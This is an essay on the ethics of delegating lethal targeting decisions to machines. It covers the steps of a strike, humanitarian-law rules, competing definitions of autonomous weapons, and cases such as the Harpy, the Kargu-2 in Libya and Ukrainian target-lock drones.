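# The ethics of delegating lethal targeting decisions to AI, from remote control to full autonomy

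## What a targeting decision consists of

A targeting decision consists of the judgement that one may attack a particular person or object, together with the decision to attack it. For most of history soldiers and their commanders made the whole decision themselves, but they can now delegate part or all of it to a machine. At one end of the range is a remotely piloted aircraft, whose crew sits far away, watches a video feed and fires the missile. At the other end is a weapon that a soldier switches on and that then strikes targets nobody picked out individually.

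Critics of delegation argue that killing by machine violates human dignity, or that it leaves nobody accountable for wrongful deaths. Defenders reply that machines do not panic or take revenge and might spare civilians. States have discussed rules for more than a decade. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that states at a UN conference in November 2026 agreed to two more years of talks but did not commit to binding rules. Much of the argument depends on which part of the targeting decision a machine takes over.

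### One strike, step by step

Military writers often break an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess. The philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026) use this "kill chain" in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* to separate the tasks that a machine might perform alone. In an invented but ordinary case, an army is holding a river crossing and expects tanks.

A surveillance drone sends back an image of a warm shape under some trees at the edge of a village (find). Analysts work out exactly where and what it is (fix). It might be a tank, a burnt-out wreck, an inflatable decoy or a combine harvester, and a tank might belong to their own side. Then they keep it in view (track) and learn whether the crew is aboard and who goes in and out of the house thirty metres away. These are all factual judgements, with right answers that do not depend on anyone's values. A sharper camera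 helps with most of them, and investigators could later check whether the analysts were right.

At the fourth step (target), the commander decides whether to strike and, if so, when and with what weapon. This depends partly on facts, such as how far the fragments will fly and how many people are probably in the house. But whether two or three likely civilian deaths would be excessive for the sake of one tank is a value judgement, not something a sensor can measure. So is whether to risk the drone on a closer look, or to give up an hour of surprise so that the family has time to leave.

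Then somebody fires (engage). In the seconds before impact, a child may walk up to the tank. Noticing the child is a factual task, but deciding whether to divert the missile and miss the tank is an evaluative one. Afterwards the staff check what they hit and whom they hurt (assess). This is also a factual task, but if someone proposes a second strike, every earlier question has to be answered again, now with wounded men beside the wreck.

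Factual and evaluative judgements overlap when a weapon has to act on a probability. Suppose software accurately puts the chance that a shape is a tank at 90 per cent. Whether that is enough to fire on is a value judgement, because it depends on how bad it would be to hit a farmer in a harvester and how bad it would be to let a tank through. Anyone who writes a fixed threshold into a weapon therefore makes that judgement in advance, for cases they will never see. *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), a statement by the US delegation to the UN talks, raised a version of this problem when it listed among the open questions when a commander may lawfully rely on a machine's assessment that something is a military objective.

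Some steps are more problematic to delegate to a machine than others. Lundgren and Wood find it much less fraught for a machine to track a target that a person has identified than for a machine to find the target and a person to track it. This seems right, because once analysts have identified an enemy tank, keeping a camera on it creates few ways to kill the wrong people, whereas a mistake in identifying the target carries through every later step.

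### What the law requires of an attacker

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, covers attacks with any weapon. Three of its rules apply to the steps above, and their standard wording comes from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, and to aim only at combatants and military objects. A soldier is a combatant even when asleep in a tent, and a farmer walking past is a civilian even if he carries a shotgun. An attacker who cannot tell which one he is looking at must presume that the person is a civilian.

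The permission to kill the sleeping soldier needs explaining, since he threatens no one at that moment. The usual explanation is that he belongs to an organised force that fights through its members, so killing him weakens the force, and that enemy soldiers run the same risk from him once he wakes. The permission does not depend on guilt, so it covers even a conscript who has harmed nobody. Civilians are protected except while they take a direct part in the fighting. A soldier who surrenders, or is too badly wounded to fight, has left the fighting, and the reason for killing him no longer applies. Whether someone is a lawful target can therefore change within a second, as when a soldier raises his hands to surrender. Some philosophers deny that both sides have the same moral permission to kill, because they think a soldier who resists an invasion has done nothing to lose his right to life.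 The law nevertheless gives both sides the same permission.

Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A strike on a tank that has broken down and is waiting for a tow is very hard to defend if a family of five is in the house beside it. If the same tank is about to fire on the only bridge by which a trapped brigade can withdraw, a commander has a much better case for the strike. There is no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, so two conscientious commanders can disagree.

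An attacker must take precautions to protect civilians even when a strike would pass the other two tests. This means checking the target, choosing the weapon and time that put the fewest civilians at risk, giving warning where circumstances permit, and calling off the attack if the situation changes. If the family leaves for the fields every morning at seven, a commander who strikes at half past six and gains nothing by striking early breaks this rule, even if the expected deaths were not excessive.

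The rules require different mixes of factual and evaluative judgement. Distinction is mostly factual when the target is a tank, but less so when the target is a person. Whether a villager who carries a crate to a gun position is taking a direct part in the fighting depends partly on what ought to count as direct participation. Lundgren and Wood judge that machines identify vehicles and other platforms more reliably than they establish whether a person is a combatant. Proportionality is fundamentally evaluative. Precautions are also evaluative, though to a lesser degree, because the law requires only "feasible" care and somebody has to judge what is feasible.

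### What makes a weapon autonomous

A weapon system is autonomous because of what it does, regardless of its appearance or how sophisticated its software is. The US Department of Defense applies the term to any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets" without further operator input. Selecting and engaging means picking out a target and applying force to it. A weapon still counts as autonomous when an operator is watching and can stop the attack, provided it would continue without the operator's input. Lundgren and Wood call this the standard view and find it among states, campaigners and academic critics of such weapons.

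As the International Committee of the Red Cross describes it, a person activates the weapon, which then triggers force by itself when data from its sensors match a target profile, a general pattern that stands for a kind of target. The pattern might be the radar echo of a tank. The *AWS Guide for Diplomats* (2024), from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning body, gives facial recognition as an example. According to the news outlet Anews, the operator may therefore not know precisely which target the weapon will strike, or when and where.

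The two definitions classify most weapons the same way, but they might differ if a crew sees five enemy tanks on a road and launches a missile towards them, and the missile's own radar picks one. Under US policy this is a semi-autonomous weapon system, because it engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. One could call it autonomous under the Red Cross's wording, because a match between radar data and a profile determined which tank the missile hit, and when. The difference could lead to deaths if the column turned off the road during the flight and something else that matched the profile drove into view.

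No agreed international definition settles such cases. The United States observed in a 2024 submission that the lack of consensus about which weapons were in question had led to diverging views about future outcomes. In September 2026 government experts agreed on wording for their own work under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons. It covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, their chair called it a "working characterization" and explained that whether a system is covered depends on its capability, regardless of the purpose it was designed for. He also distinguished a group of targets that the attackers themselves have determined, such as a particular formation, from a class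 of targets within which the system chooses. A weapon that chooses within a class is still covered. That seems to put the five tanks on the American side of the line. In an earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the same experts wrote that a weapon does not leave the category merely because a human operator sets the parameters of its targets.

Lundgren and Wood object that a test based on capability includes weapons meant only for objects, because debris from an intercepted missile can kill people below. The objection is fair, but a test based on design purpose would let a manufacturer remove a weapon from the category by describing it differently.

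Other definitions require more of a weapon before it counts as autonomous. Until recently, Britain's Ministry of Defence called a system "autonomous" only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed the ministry to declare that it possessed no fully autonomous weapons. This definition is plainly flawed because it excludes nearly every weapon people are arguing about. Taddeo and Blanchard proposed in 2022 that an autonomous weapon must be an artificial agent that changes its own internal states in pursuit of a goal, and that it may also change its own rules. Lundgren and Wood object that no state could lawfully field a weapon that rewrites its rules in combat, since nobody could test it properly beforehand. They conclude that the definition settles the ethical question before anyone has discussed it. Their argument works against any definition that requires a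 weapon to learn in the field, but it seems overstated as a criticism of Taddeo and Blanchard, whose definition doesn't require a weapon to change its rules. It does require changes to internal states, but quite simple software makes those.

Engineers have no clear technical line between automation and autonomy either. "Automated" usually suggests a machine that follows a short fixed routine, and "autonomous" one that copes with more varied surroundings. Lundgren and Wood treat the difference as a sliding scale of how much a machine does without direction. They insist that machines only execute processes and never make decisions in the morally relevant sense, while the Future of Life Institute describes algorithms as making the decision to take a life. One can apply the standard definition without settling whether machines make decisions.

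Whether a weapon uses artificial intelligence is a separate question from whether it is autonomous. A landmine uses a pressure plate, not a computer, to select and engage whoever steps on it, and Lundgren and Wood count it as autonomous under the standard view (though US policy exempts mines from its rules on autonomy). A drone may use AI to steer around obstacles while a pilot picks every target and fires every shot. AI matters to the ethics mainly because it lets a weapon search for kinds of target that a pressure plate could not identify, and because, as Anews notes, it may make the weapon's behaviour harder to predict or explain.

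### In, on and out of the loop

A common shorthand classifies weapons by the human's role in the "loop" of selecting and engaging targets. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself unless a supervisor vetoes the attack. With a human out of the loop, nobody is involved in the attack after the weapon is activated.

The reference entry *Warfare* (2026) applies these labels to a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within a zone. The commander can switch the gun off, so perhaps there is someone on the loop. But the gun reacts far faster than any supervisor could, so the entry places it out of the loop, adding that the difference between on and out is generally one of degree. That is surely correct, since a veto has the same place in the diagram whether it leaves the supervisor a minute to act or half a second. The vocabulary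 can also mislead, because *Warfare* calls on-the-loop weapons semi-autonomous, whereas US policy keeps that word for weapons whose operator has selected the target and classes supervised weapons as autonomous.

The labels also cover only the end of the cycle, so they fit poorly with decision-support systems, which are programs that propose or rank targets. A person approves a target, and a separate weapon, perhaps a piloted aircraft, carries out the strike. Such a program is not an autonomous weapon, since it applies no force, and a human is in the loop. Yet at the river crossing it might have done all the finding and fixing and produced a list with the tank ranked third. If the commander works down the list without checking it, the software has in effect selected the target.

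The sentry gun and the ranked list thus take over different parts of the targeting decision. Whether either is objectionable depends on what changes morally when a machine rather than a person selects the target, and on how much delegation it takes to make that difference.

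## Degrees of delegation in existing weapons

Armies already own weapons at nearly every stage between an aircraft whose crew picks each target and a munition that reportedly finds its own. These weapons differ in at least six respects, and a single weapon may leave a great deal to the machine in some respects and very little in others.

### What varies from weapon to weapon

Existing weapons differ most obviously in how specifically a person has chosen the target. A gunner may choose a particular vehicle, a commander a particular convoy, and a planner any vehicle of a certain type. An order to attack any tank covers tanks that nobody on the attacking side has seen, so the weapon has to determine whether an object it detects is one the planner meant to attack.

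Weapons also differ in what a person can do before impact, which the labels "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe. This can change during a single flight, since many operators approve a launch and then lose all control over the missile.

The degree of delegation also depends on how long the weapon searches and over what area. A commander who has just seen that a road is empty can be fairly sure it will stay empty for the next minute, but much less sure about that evening. With a longer range, there is also more ground that somebody would have to know about, because a tenfold increase in range increases the area a weapon can reach a hundredfold. A munition that can fly five kilometres from its launcher could in principle strike anywhere within about 79 square kilometres, and one that can fly fifty kilometres could strike anywhere within about 7,900. These figures are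 upper limits, since operators may confine the search to a smaller area.

Targets may be objects or people. Bode and Watts (2023), who survey 24 weapons in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, argue that an armoured vehicle has a lasting connection with an army, whereas a bridge is a military objective only at certain times and a person's status can also change. Lundgren and Wood note that even a weapon meant only for use against equipment may be lethal by design, because its makers intend it to destroy vehicles with crews inside.

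The target profile may be a fixed signature, such as a radio frequency, or a pattern that software has learned from examples. Engineers can write down a fixed signature and predict which signals will match it. To produce a learned profile, they train software on, for example, thousands of pictures of lorries, and nobody can state exactly what the trained software responds to. It might rely on the shape of the cargo bed, or partly on the muddy tracks that happened to surround most of the lorries in the pictures. Software that learned before launch is much more common than software that goes on learning in combat. CEPA, a transatlantic security think tank, found no evidence that anyone had used a "self-learning" weapon on the battlefield.

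The last difference is how cluttered the surroundings are. Radar contacts on the open sea are few and mostly easy to interpret, while a street contains many things that are harder to interpret, such as delivery vans, ambulances and people carrying long thin objects. Clutter also depends on what the enemy does. Bode and Watts cite the argument that an army facing autonomous weapons does best to hide among things that confuse them, so using a weapon designed for empty ground may lead its targets to move into towns.

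Specificity, the power to intervene and the extent of the search determine how much a person leaves to the machine. The kind of target, the profile and the surroundings determine how difficult the machine's task is and how much harm a mistake would do.

### Weapons that follow a person's choice

The human crew of an MQ-9 Reaper, a large American drone, makes almost all of the targeting decision. The crew can watch a target for hours. In a typical attack, one of them keeps a laser spot on the vehicle or person while the missile flies towards it. If a child walks up in the last seconds, the crew can try to steer the missile into an empty field by moving the spot. The crew's distance from the target may raise moral questions, but these are separate from the question of delegation. If a Reaper carried out the strike on the tank at the river crossing, people would still make every judgement the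 strike required.

An army does not delegate a targeting decision when it automates navigation. Murdoch (2026) reports in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* that these drones can navigate by stored images of the terrain, so Ukrainian jamming of satellite signals affects them less. The drones are more likely to arrive, but the planner still chooses where to send them.

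A fire-and-forget missile tracks its target without the gunner's help after launch. The gunner of a Javelin, an American anti-tank missile, finds a tank in a thermal sight, locks the missile's own sensor on to the image and fires. The missile then steers itself while the gunner runs for cover. The gunner chooses the specific tank but cannot call the missile back. The flight lasts only seconds, which leaves little time for circumstances to change, but the crew could still climb out and surrender before the missile hits.

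Operator-guided loitering munitions allow a longer search, but a person conducts it. The Switchblade, made by the American company AeroVironment, carries a camera and an explosive charge. Its operator looks for a target on a screen and marks it, and the munition then follows the target if it moves. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes earlier versions of the larger model, the Switchblade 600, as able to pursue a selected target after the data link had failed. Operators still controlled them until the final dive.

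Many Ukrainian drones now have a similar function, known as "target lock", because Russian jamming often cuts the link shortly before impact. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, a Ukrainian news report from August 2026, relays how Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator and now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, described it to Business Insider. The operator finds the target in the video and marks it, and the drone's guidance software then uses the camera to correct the course and keep the target in view. If jamming interrupts the video or the command link, the drone keeps flying towards whatever the operator marked.

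Target lock is also useful when there is no jamming. The Hornet, a medium-range strike drone, communicates through a Starlink terminal, and its antenna can lose the satellite in a steep dive. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, which draws on the same interview, adds that the company The Fourth Law sells a module, the TFL-1, that gives target lock to several models of drone.

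With target lock, the operator still chooses a specific target but can no longer call off the strike. An operator who marks a lorry and then loses the picture cannot know that a bus has pulled up beside it. According to El HuffPost, target lock covers the last seconds of the flight. During those seconds, the drone is much like a Javelin missile.

### Weapons that strike whatever matches

Landmines are among the oldest and simplest weapons triggered by their victims. The person who lays a mine chooses its location but not whom it will kill. Its target profile is a single number, the weight on its pressure plate that sets it off. Anti-vehicle mines usually require much more weight than a person walking, but a child can set off many anti-personnel mines. No one can stop the explosion once the mine is triggered. A mine covers only the spot where it lies, but it can remain active for decades,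 by which time civilians may be farming the former front line.

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun on warships that fires thousands of rounds a minute at missiles which have got past the ship's other defences. In automatic mode, its computer checks the speed and course of each radar contact and fires on those that fit its criteria. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers the last two kilometres in under seven seconds, which leaves no time for the crew to approve each target. The crew decide when to switch automatic mode on and off. The targets are objects, the area is small, and the surroundings are usually open water.

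Even there, the wrong object can match the profile. During the Gulf War in 1991, the Phalanx on an American frigate fired at a cloud of chaff, the metal strips that ships release to mislead missiles, and several rounds hit the American battleship that had released it. Longer-range air defence systems, such as Patriot and Aegis, operate where friendly and civilian aircraft also fly, and their crews have shot some of these aircraft down.

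A sentry gun guards a strip of land as the Phalanx guards a ship, but its targets are people. The South Korean company Samsung Techwin developed the SGR-A1 for the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, and fitted it with cameras, a machine gun and a speaker through which it can demand a password. Published accounts differ on whether it can fire without an operator's approval, and Samsung Techwin has denied that it can. Recognising an enemy is easier in the zone because hardly anyone has a lawful reason to walk there, but someone who does walk there might be a defector or a soldier who wants to surrender.

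Radar-hunting weapons search much larger areas. The Israeli Harpy has been able to detect and attack radars by itself since the early 1990s. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023) lists its endurance as nine hours and its range as 200 kilometres. Its operators set the radio frequencies in advance and send it to an area, where it circles until it detects a matching signal, then dives at the source without needing human approval. If the radar crew switch off their radar in time, the Harpy breaks off the attack and resumes circling. Watts and Bode add that it is unclear whether armies have fielded the Harpy in its autonomous mode.

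CEPA objects to calling the Harpy fully autonomous because it cannot change its own rules and attacks only within an area and a frequency range that a person has selected, so its behaviour remains predictable. For a similar reason, CEPA treats mines and the AGM-88, an American missile that homes in on radars, as merely "automatic". CEPA is right about this predictability, which is important because an army can test a fixed rule thoroughly. But the victim may still be unpredictable. Soldiers who lay a mine can be nearly certain that it will explode under whoever steps on it and have no idea who that will be. A Harpy's operators know that it will dive at a certain kind of radar, but they may not know how many such radars are in the area or what is next to them.

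### Munitions reported to find their own targets

The V2U, a Russian loitering munition, would go further if reports about it are right. Just Security reports that Russia deployed it in February 2025, that Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and that it can reportedly use AI to perceive, select and engage targets where jamming prevents radio control. It would have the Harpy's freedom to search, but would recognise its targets with AI software instead of by detecting a radio frequency.

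The description comes from the intelligence service of a country at war with the V2U's owner. It may well be accurate, but it is hard to check. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports more evidence from the same side. Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run image-recognition software, in the wreckage of a drone, with the object-recognition code unencrypted and readable. Such code can show what kinds of object the drone could recognise. To show that the drone chose its own target, investigators would also have to rule out that an operator had marked the target before the link failed, which would require something like a flight log or a recording of the radio traffic.

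Ukraine's drones may be doing some of this too. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, a Ukrainian news report of September 2026, explains that an operator can guide a drone to the target area, where the drone finds and identifies the target independently. The report also quotes an observation that AI helps select and recognise targets in practically every long-range strike on Russian logistics that Ukrainian units show in public. Zhluktenko is more cautious, saying that all systems now on the battlefield have a human in the loop to a considerable degree. The two accounts are compatible if a human chooses a stretch of supply road and the software then selects a lorry on it.

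McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, writes that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield, although Russia and Ukraine have both fielded drones that recognise targets and guide themselves to them. She thinks a single battlefield could plausibly have hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones within a few years. Reporting from 2026 supports the claim that target lock is common. It also suggests that some drones on both sides probably search for targets after launch, but nobody has published a reliable count.

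The table places these weapons on the six axes. The entries for the SGR-A1 and the V2U rest on disputed or one-sided accounts.

| Weapon | What a person has chosen | What a person can do before impact | Search by the weapon | Targets | Target profile | Usual surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 with laser-guided missile | This vehicle or person | Approve, then try to steer the missile away | None; the crew search | Objects and people | None | Any, including towns |
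| Fire-and-forget missile (Javelin) | This vehicle | Approve the launch, then nothing | None; it tracks for seconds | Mostly vehicles | Image of the chosen target | Battlefield |
| Switchblade with terminal guidance | This vehicle or person | Approve, and call off while the link holds | None; it tracks during the final dive | Objects and people | Image of the chosen target | Any, including towns |
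| Phalanx in automatic mode | Anything on a threatening course | Veto, within seconds | As long as it is switched on, over about two kilometres | Missiles and aircraft | Fixed limits on speed and course | Mostly open sea |
| SGR-A1 | Anyone in the zone | Approve, according to the maker | Continuous, over a fixed strip | People | Heat, movement and shape | Closed border zone |
| Harpy | Any radar on preset frequencies | Nothing, in autonomous mode | Up to nine hours, up to 200 kilometres away | Radars, and whoever is beside them | Fixed frequencies | Varies |
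| V2U, as Ukraine describes it | Perhaps any object of a certain type | Nothing | Unknown | Unknown | Probably learned | Battlefield, with jamming |
| Landmine | Whoever or whatever presses the plate | Nothing | Up to decades, on one spot | People or vehicles | A fixed weight | Whatever the place becomes |

### What makers claim and what outsiders can check

Most public knowledge about loitering munitions comes from the companies that sell them. Bode and Watts drew on brochures, official statements, news reports and social media to survey 24 munitions that at least 16 states had acquired. Three mainly attack radars, eight mainly attack armoured vehicles, and thirteen mainly attack soldiers and unarmoured vehicles.

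Makers presented most of the munitions in the survey as needing an operator to designate or confirm the target. A majority reportedly had a "wave-off" function, which lets the operator abort a strike if, for example, a civilian walks into view. But all 24 appeared to have some automatic navigation, and at least eight reportedly had software that recognises targets or objects. Bode and Watts concluded that many had a latent capability to identify, select and strike targets without human intervention. As far as anyone could tell, their makers or owners did not use this capability.

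Fourteen of the surveyed munitions can carry fragmentation warheads for use against people, and makers advertised 18 for use in populated areas. Those designed to attack people and armour can stay airborne for 15 minutes to six hours and fly five to fifty kilometres. Some can be launched from another aircraft, which extends their reach. Bode and Watts found references to AI in targeting for only two of the munitions, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2. They finished the survey in April 2023, so it provides no evidence about the V2U.

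In weapons advertising, "autonomous" often means less than it seems to. Elbit Systems advertised its SkyStriker as "fully autonomous" in striking targets that an operator has designated, and WB Group offered a "fully autonomous attack mode" for its Warmate on targets that somebody has selected. Both descriptions fit target lock. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, quoted by Bode and Watts, says companies talk up autonomous features that often consist of flight corrections on the way to a target that a person identified.

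Bode and Watts cite evidence given to a British parliamentary committee that arms companies play up autonomy in their marketing and play it down under scrutiny from bodies such as the United Nations. They also report that AeroVironment's chief executive said the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today". That claim is about what is possible and is not evidence that any Switchblade has flown such a mission.

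A company's brochure is evidence of what it wants customers or critics to believe about a weapon. A test or a captured drone is better evidence of what the weapon can do, but knowing what soldiers had it do in a particular attack requires records or witnesses, which outsiders very rarely have.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that a weapon attacked people without human approval rests on one paragraph in a UN report of more than 500 pages. In 2021 a panel of experts on Libya reported that forces allied with the government had attacked supply convoys and retreating fighters loyal to General Khalifa Haftar in March 2020. The panel wrote that these forces used drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a Turkish quadcopter. It said the weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to the operator, and called this "a true 'fire, forget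 and find' capability".

Bode and Watts point out that the paragraph does not specify whether the Kargu-2 was in autonomous or manual mode. The paragraph also does not state outright that the drone killed or hurt anyone, although the report mentions significant casualties in the battle.

The absence of a data link is consistent with at least three kinds of attack. An operator might have marked a lorry on the screen and then lost the connection, as happens with target lock. An operator might have sent the drone to a set of coordinates, a method that its maker, STM, had advertised in a 2018 video. Or the drone might have searched an area for anything that looked like a lorry and selected the target itself, which it would not have done in the other two cases. The panel's word "find" suggests a search, but the paragraph gives no details that would confirm one.

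STM has made conflicting statements about the Kargu-2's autonomy. Before the UN report, the company advertised the drone as having "both autonomous and manual modes" and as using deep learning, and its video appeared to show the drone identifying and striking a parked pick-up truck. After the report, STM said in its material that the operator fully performs each strike. Its chief executive at the time said that the drone could not select a target and attack unless an operator pushed the button. Bode and Watts think that STM probably changed its description, not the drone. The new language followed worldwide press coverage of the report, which supports their view.

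CEPA writes that the panel could not provide any evidence that the drone was used autonomously. It also reports that an engineer who helped develop the drone said privately that STM does not program it to attack without human supervision. That account carries some weight, but the engineer is anonymous and has an interest in the matter. On the evidence so far, STM advertised something like autonomous attack and the Kargu-2 was quite possibly capable of it, but no one has verified that it attacked autonomously in Libya.

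### Operation Spiderweb and the scattered tanks

In June 2025 Ukraine took small quadcopters deep into Russia in lorries and launched them at military aircraft parked on airfields. Ukraine says it hit 41 aircraft. Accounts differ slightly on who or what chose the individual targets. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could then adjust course after losing the signal, identify and prioritise targets by computer vision, and detonate on impact. According to Ukraine's account, relayed by UNIAN, drones that lost the signal used AI to continue along a planned route, and their warheads activated automatically when they detected targets.

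In the first account, a person chose a group of aircraft and the software may have chosen among them. In the second, it is less clear that anyone had chosen a particular group on a screen for the drones that had lost contact, though planners had certainly chosen the airfields and routes. This uncertainty affects whether the drones were semi-autonomous under US policy, but it matters less for the danger to civilians. A bomber on a military airfield is large, stationary and resembles little else, so even a drone that selected its own target could have identified one easily.

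Moving targets are harder cases because a specific order can become a general one while the weapon is in the air. US policy gives "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example of a specific target group. An article in Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones at such a formation 20 minutes after reconnaissance spotted it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may search for individual tanks nearby. According to the article, doing so would arguably break the chain of human judgement that began with the decision to attack the formation.

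Once the tanks move, the order quickly stops identifying specific targets. A tank driving at 30 kilometres per hour can be ten kilometres away after 20 minutes, somewhere within a circle of about 314 square kilometres. After 40 minutes the circle is four times as large. It might also contain a tank that the brigade's own side has captured, or one whose crew are trying to surrender. A thermal camera can't show which formation a tank belonged to half an hour ago, so in practice the drones would have to treat any tank in the circle as one of the originals, even though the commander approved attacks only on the originals.

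A commander could limit this in advance by allowing the drones to attack only tanks that sensors have tracked continuously since a person identified them, or by having the order expire after a fixed time. Existing weapons already have settings for a missing target. Watts and Bode report that the Harpy NG, a newer version of the Harpy, can either attack a secondary target or ditch itself in a designated area if it can't find the target its operator chose. Two swarms with different settings could therefore behave very differently against the same formation.

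### Capability and mode of use

The Altius 600 and 700, drones made by the American company Anduril, show that a weapon may be capable of more autonomy than its owner allows. Just Security describes them as able to recognise and track targets, coordinate group attacks under one person's command, and carry out the whole mission. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator on the loop. But in a 2023 interview its chief executive said that once the drone identifies a potential target, the operator must make the final decision to engage or abort. If so, soldiers use a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. Both the drones' capabilities and the limits on their use are Anduril's own claims.

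Just Security concludes that a weapon is autonomous partly because somebody chooses to let it act on its own. This is right for determining who selected the target in a particular attack. If an operator examined the picture and approved the strike, the drone's ability to proceed without approval made no difference. The conclusion is less helpful for assessing what an army could do next month. Bode and Watts worry that an army with a latent capability will eventually use it to gain an advantage, and Russian jamming gives Ukrainian crews a reason to do so. Whether legal definitions should follow capability or use is a separate question.

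Some munitions are designed to operate at more than one point on the scale. The Mini Harpy carries both a radar seeker and a camera. Watts and Bode cite a description in which it can attack fully autonomously when it homes in on a radar signal, but needs human guidance when it uses the camera against a target that emits nothing. Its place on the scale therefore depends on which sensor it is using.

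Even within one mode, there may be no sharp boundary between following a target and finding one. Suppose an operator marks a lorry, the link fails, and the lorry passes behind a barn. The software waits and resumes the chase when a lorry comes out on the other side. If it can wait only two seconds, this is almost certainly the same lorry. An engineer could extend the limit to 20 seconds, so that the drone also catches lorries that stop behind the barn, and then to five minutes, and could widen the area in which the software looks. At some setting, the drone is hunting for any lorry rather than following the one the operator marked. Each adjustment is small and made for a sensible reason, and the drone would look the same to a crew watching from the ground.

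### Why there is no single scale

These weapons are hard to rank from least to most autonomous. Lundgren and Wood recommend looking at autonomy function by function, and their template for a definition has blanks for the "level" of autonomy, the functions, and the class of target. This approach works for describing one weapon, but it is harder to use for comparing two.

A weapon clearly involves more delegation than another if it goes at least as far on every axis and further on at least one. An Altius that attacks unless its operator objects involves more delegation than one that waits for approval, all else being equal. But often each weapon goes further than the other on some axis. This rule then ranks neither higher, so it gives only what mathematicians call a partial order.

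The Harpy attacks radars without anyone's approval. A decision-support system that lists people as targets and waits for an officer to approve each name delegates less on approval but more on the kind of target, so neither is simply more autonomous than the other. Even a landmine, which is at or near the extreme on most of the axes, does not exceed the Harpy on all of them, because a mine covers one spot and the Harpy can search far from its launcher.

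Autonomy can reasonably be defined by how much the human has handed over, regardless of the kind of target, but this definition does not rank weapons on a single scale either, because choosing the target and being able to stop the attack are separate kinds of control. A Javelin gunner chooses a particular tank but cannot recall the missile. The supervisor of an Altius in on-the-loop mode may leave the choice of tank to the software but can still stop the attack.

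Anyone who still wants a single score has to decide how much each axis counts. Suppose the absence of approval adds *a* points, having people as targets adds *p* points, and the Harpy and the list of names are otherwise alike. The Harpy then scores higher than the list only if *a* is greater than *p*. No test could supply these two numbers, because they represent how bad it is for a machine to act without approval and how bad it is for a machine to pick out a human being.

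## What changes morally when a machine selects the target

Delegation is easy to confuse with distance, which may make killing feel less real to a Reaper's crew but leaves the judgement with them.

### What distance alone does not change

The philosopher Bradley Jay Strawser argued in 2010 that armies sometimes have a duty to use remote weapons. His principle is that someone who orders a subordinate to pursue a good goal should, other things being equal, avoid exposing the subordinate to potentially lethal risk, unless the risk helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means could not. If a robot can defuse a bomb as well as a soldier can, an officer who sends the soldier risks a life needlessly. By the same reasoning, a commander should not send a pilot over enemy guns to carry out a justified strike when a remotely piloted aircraft would do equally well. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics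 of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes him as saying that drones continue a long history of "removing a warrior ever farther from his foe".

The principle applies only if the goal is good and the safer means does not violate the demands of justice or make the world worse. So the duty does not hold if the drone kills more civilians than the alternative would, or if the crew's safety tempts a government into strikes it should not make.

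Strawser and two colleagues later called a similar argument for fully autonomous weapons compelling. It seems weaker than the original, because a Reaper crew at a base far from the war face almost no physical danger, so replacing them with software protects hardly anyone. The argument has more force for drone operators who work within range of enemy artillery. In both cases, though, it holds only if using the machine is as just as using the person it replaces, which critics of delegation deny.

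### From judging a case to adopting a rule

The commander at the river crossing who orders a strike on the tank judges a single case. A commander who launches a weapon that searches for tanks adopts a rule that it is acceptable to attack whatever matches the profile within a certain area for the next few hours.

A person judging a case can take account of anything about it, including things that nobody foresaw. Suppose a tank is towing an ambulance out of a river. The tank still matches the weapon's target profile, and its planners are unlikely to have written an exception for this situation. Programmers can add exceptions, but only for situations that they have thought of and that the weapon's sensors can detect.

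Rules also have advantages. The philosopher MacIntosh (2017) holds that deploying a robot is not much different from deploying a soldier, because the commander does not directly control either afterwards. Elsewhere he argues that robots would perfect the rule of law because they could enforce it without human bias. He is right that lawyers can examine a rule calmly and at length, while a frightened nineteen-year-old at a checkpoint has a second or two. But commanders rely on soldiers to notice when an order does not fit the situation. A soldier told to stop every vehicle at a bridge, for example, will probably let a fire engine through.

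### Whom the attacker intends to kill

A sniper who fires at a man in a window intends to kill that man. If she learns that he is a journalist and not an artillery spotter, she no longer has a reason to shoot. A crew that launches a Harpy intends to destroy any radar transmitting on certain frequencies, with no particular radar in mind.

Soldiers have long killed under general orders. A sentry told to shoot anyone who crosses the wire applies a rule somebody else wrote. But before he fires, he sees a person, decides the order applies to that person, and intends to kill them. When an autonomous weapon guards the same wire, nobody forms an intention about the particular person who crosses it.

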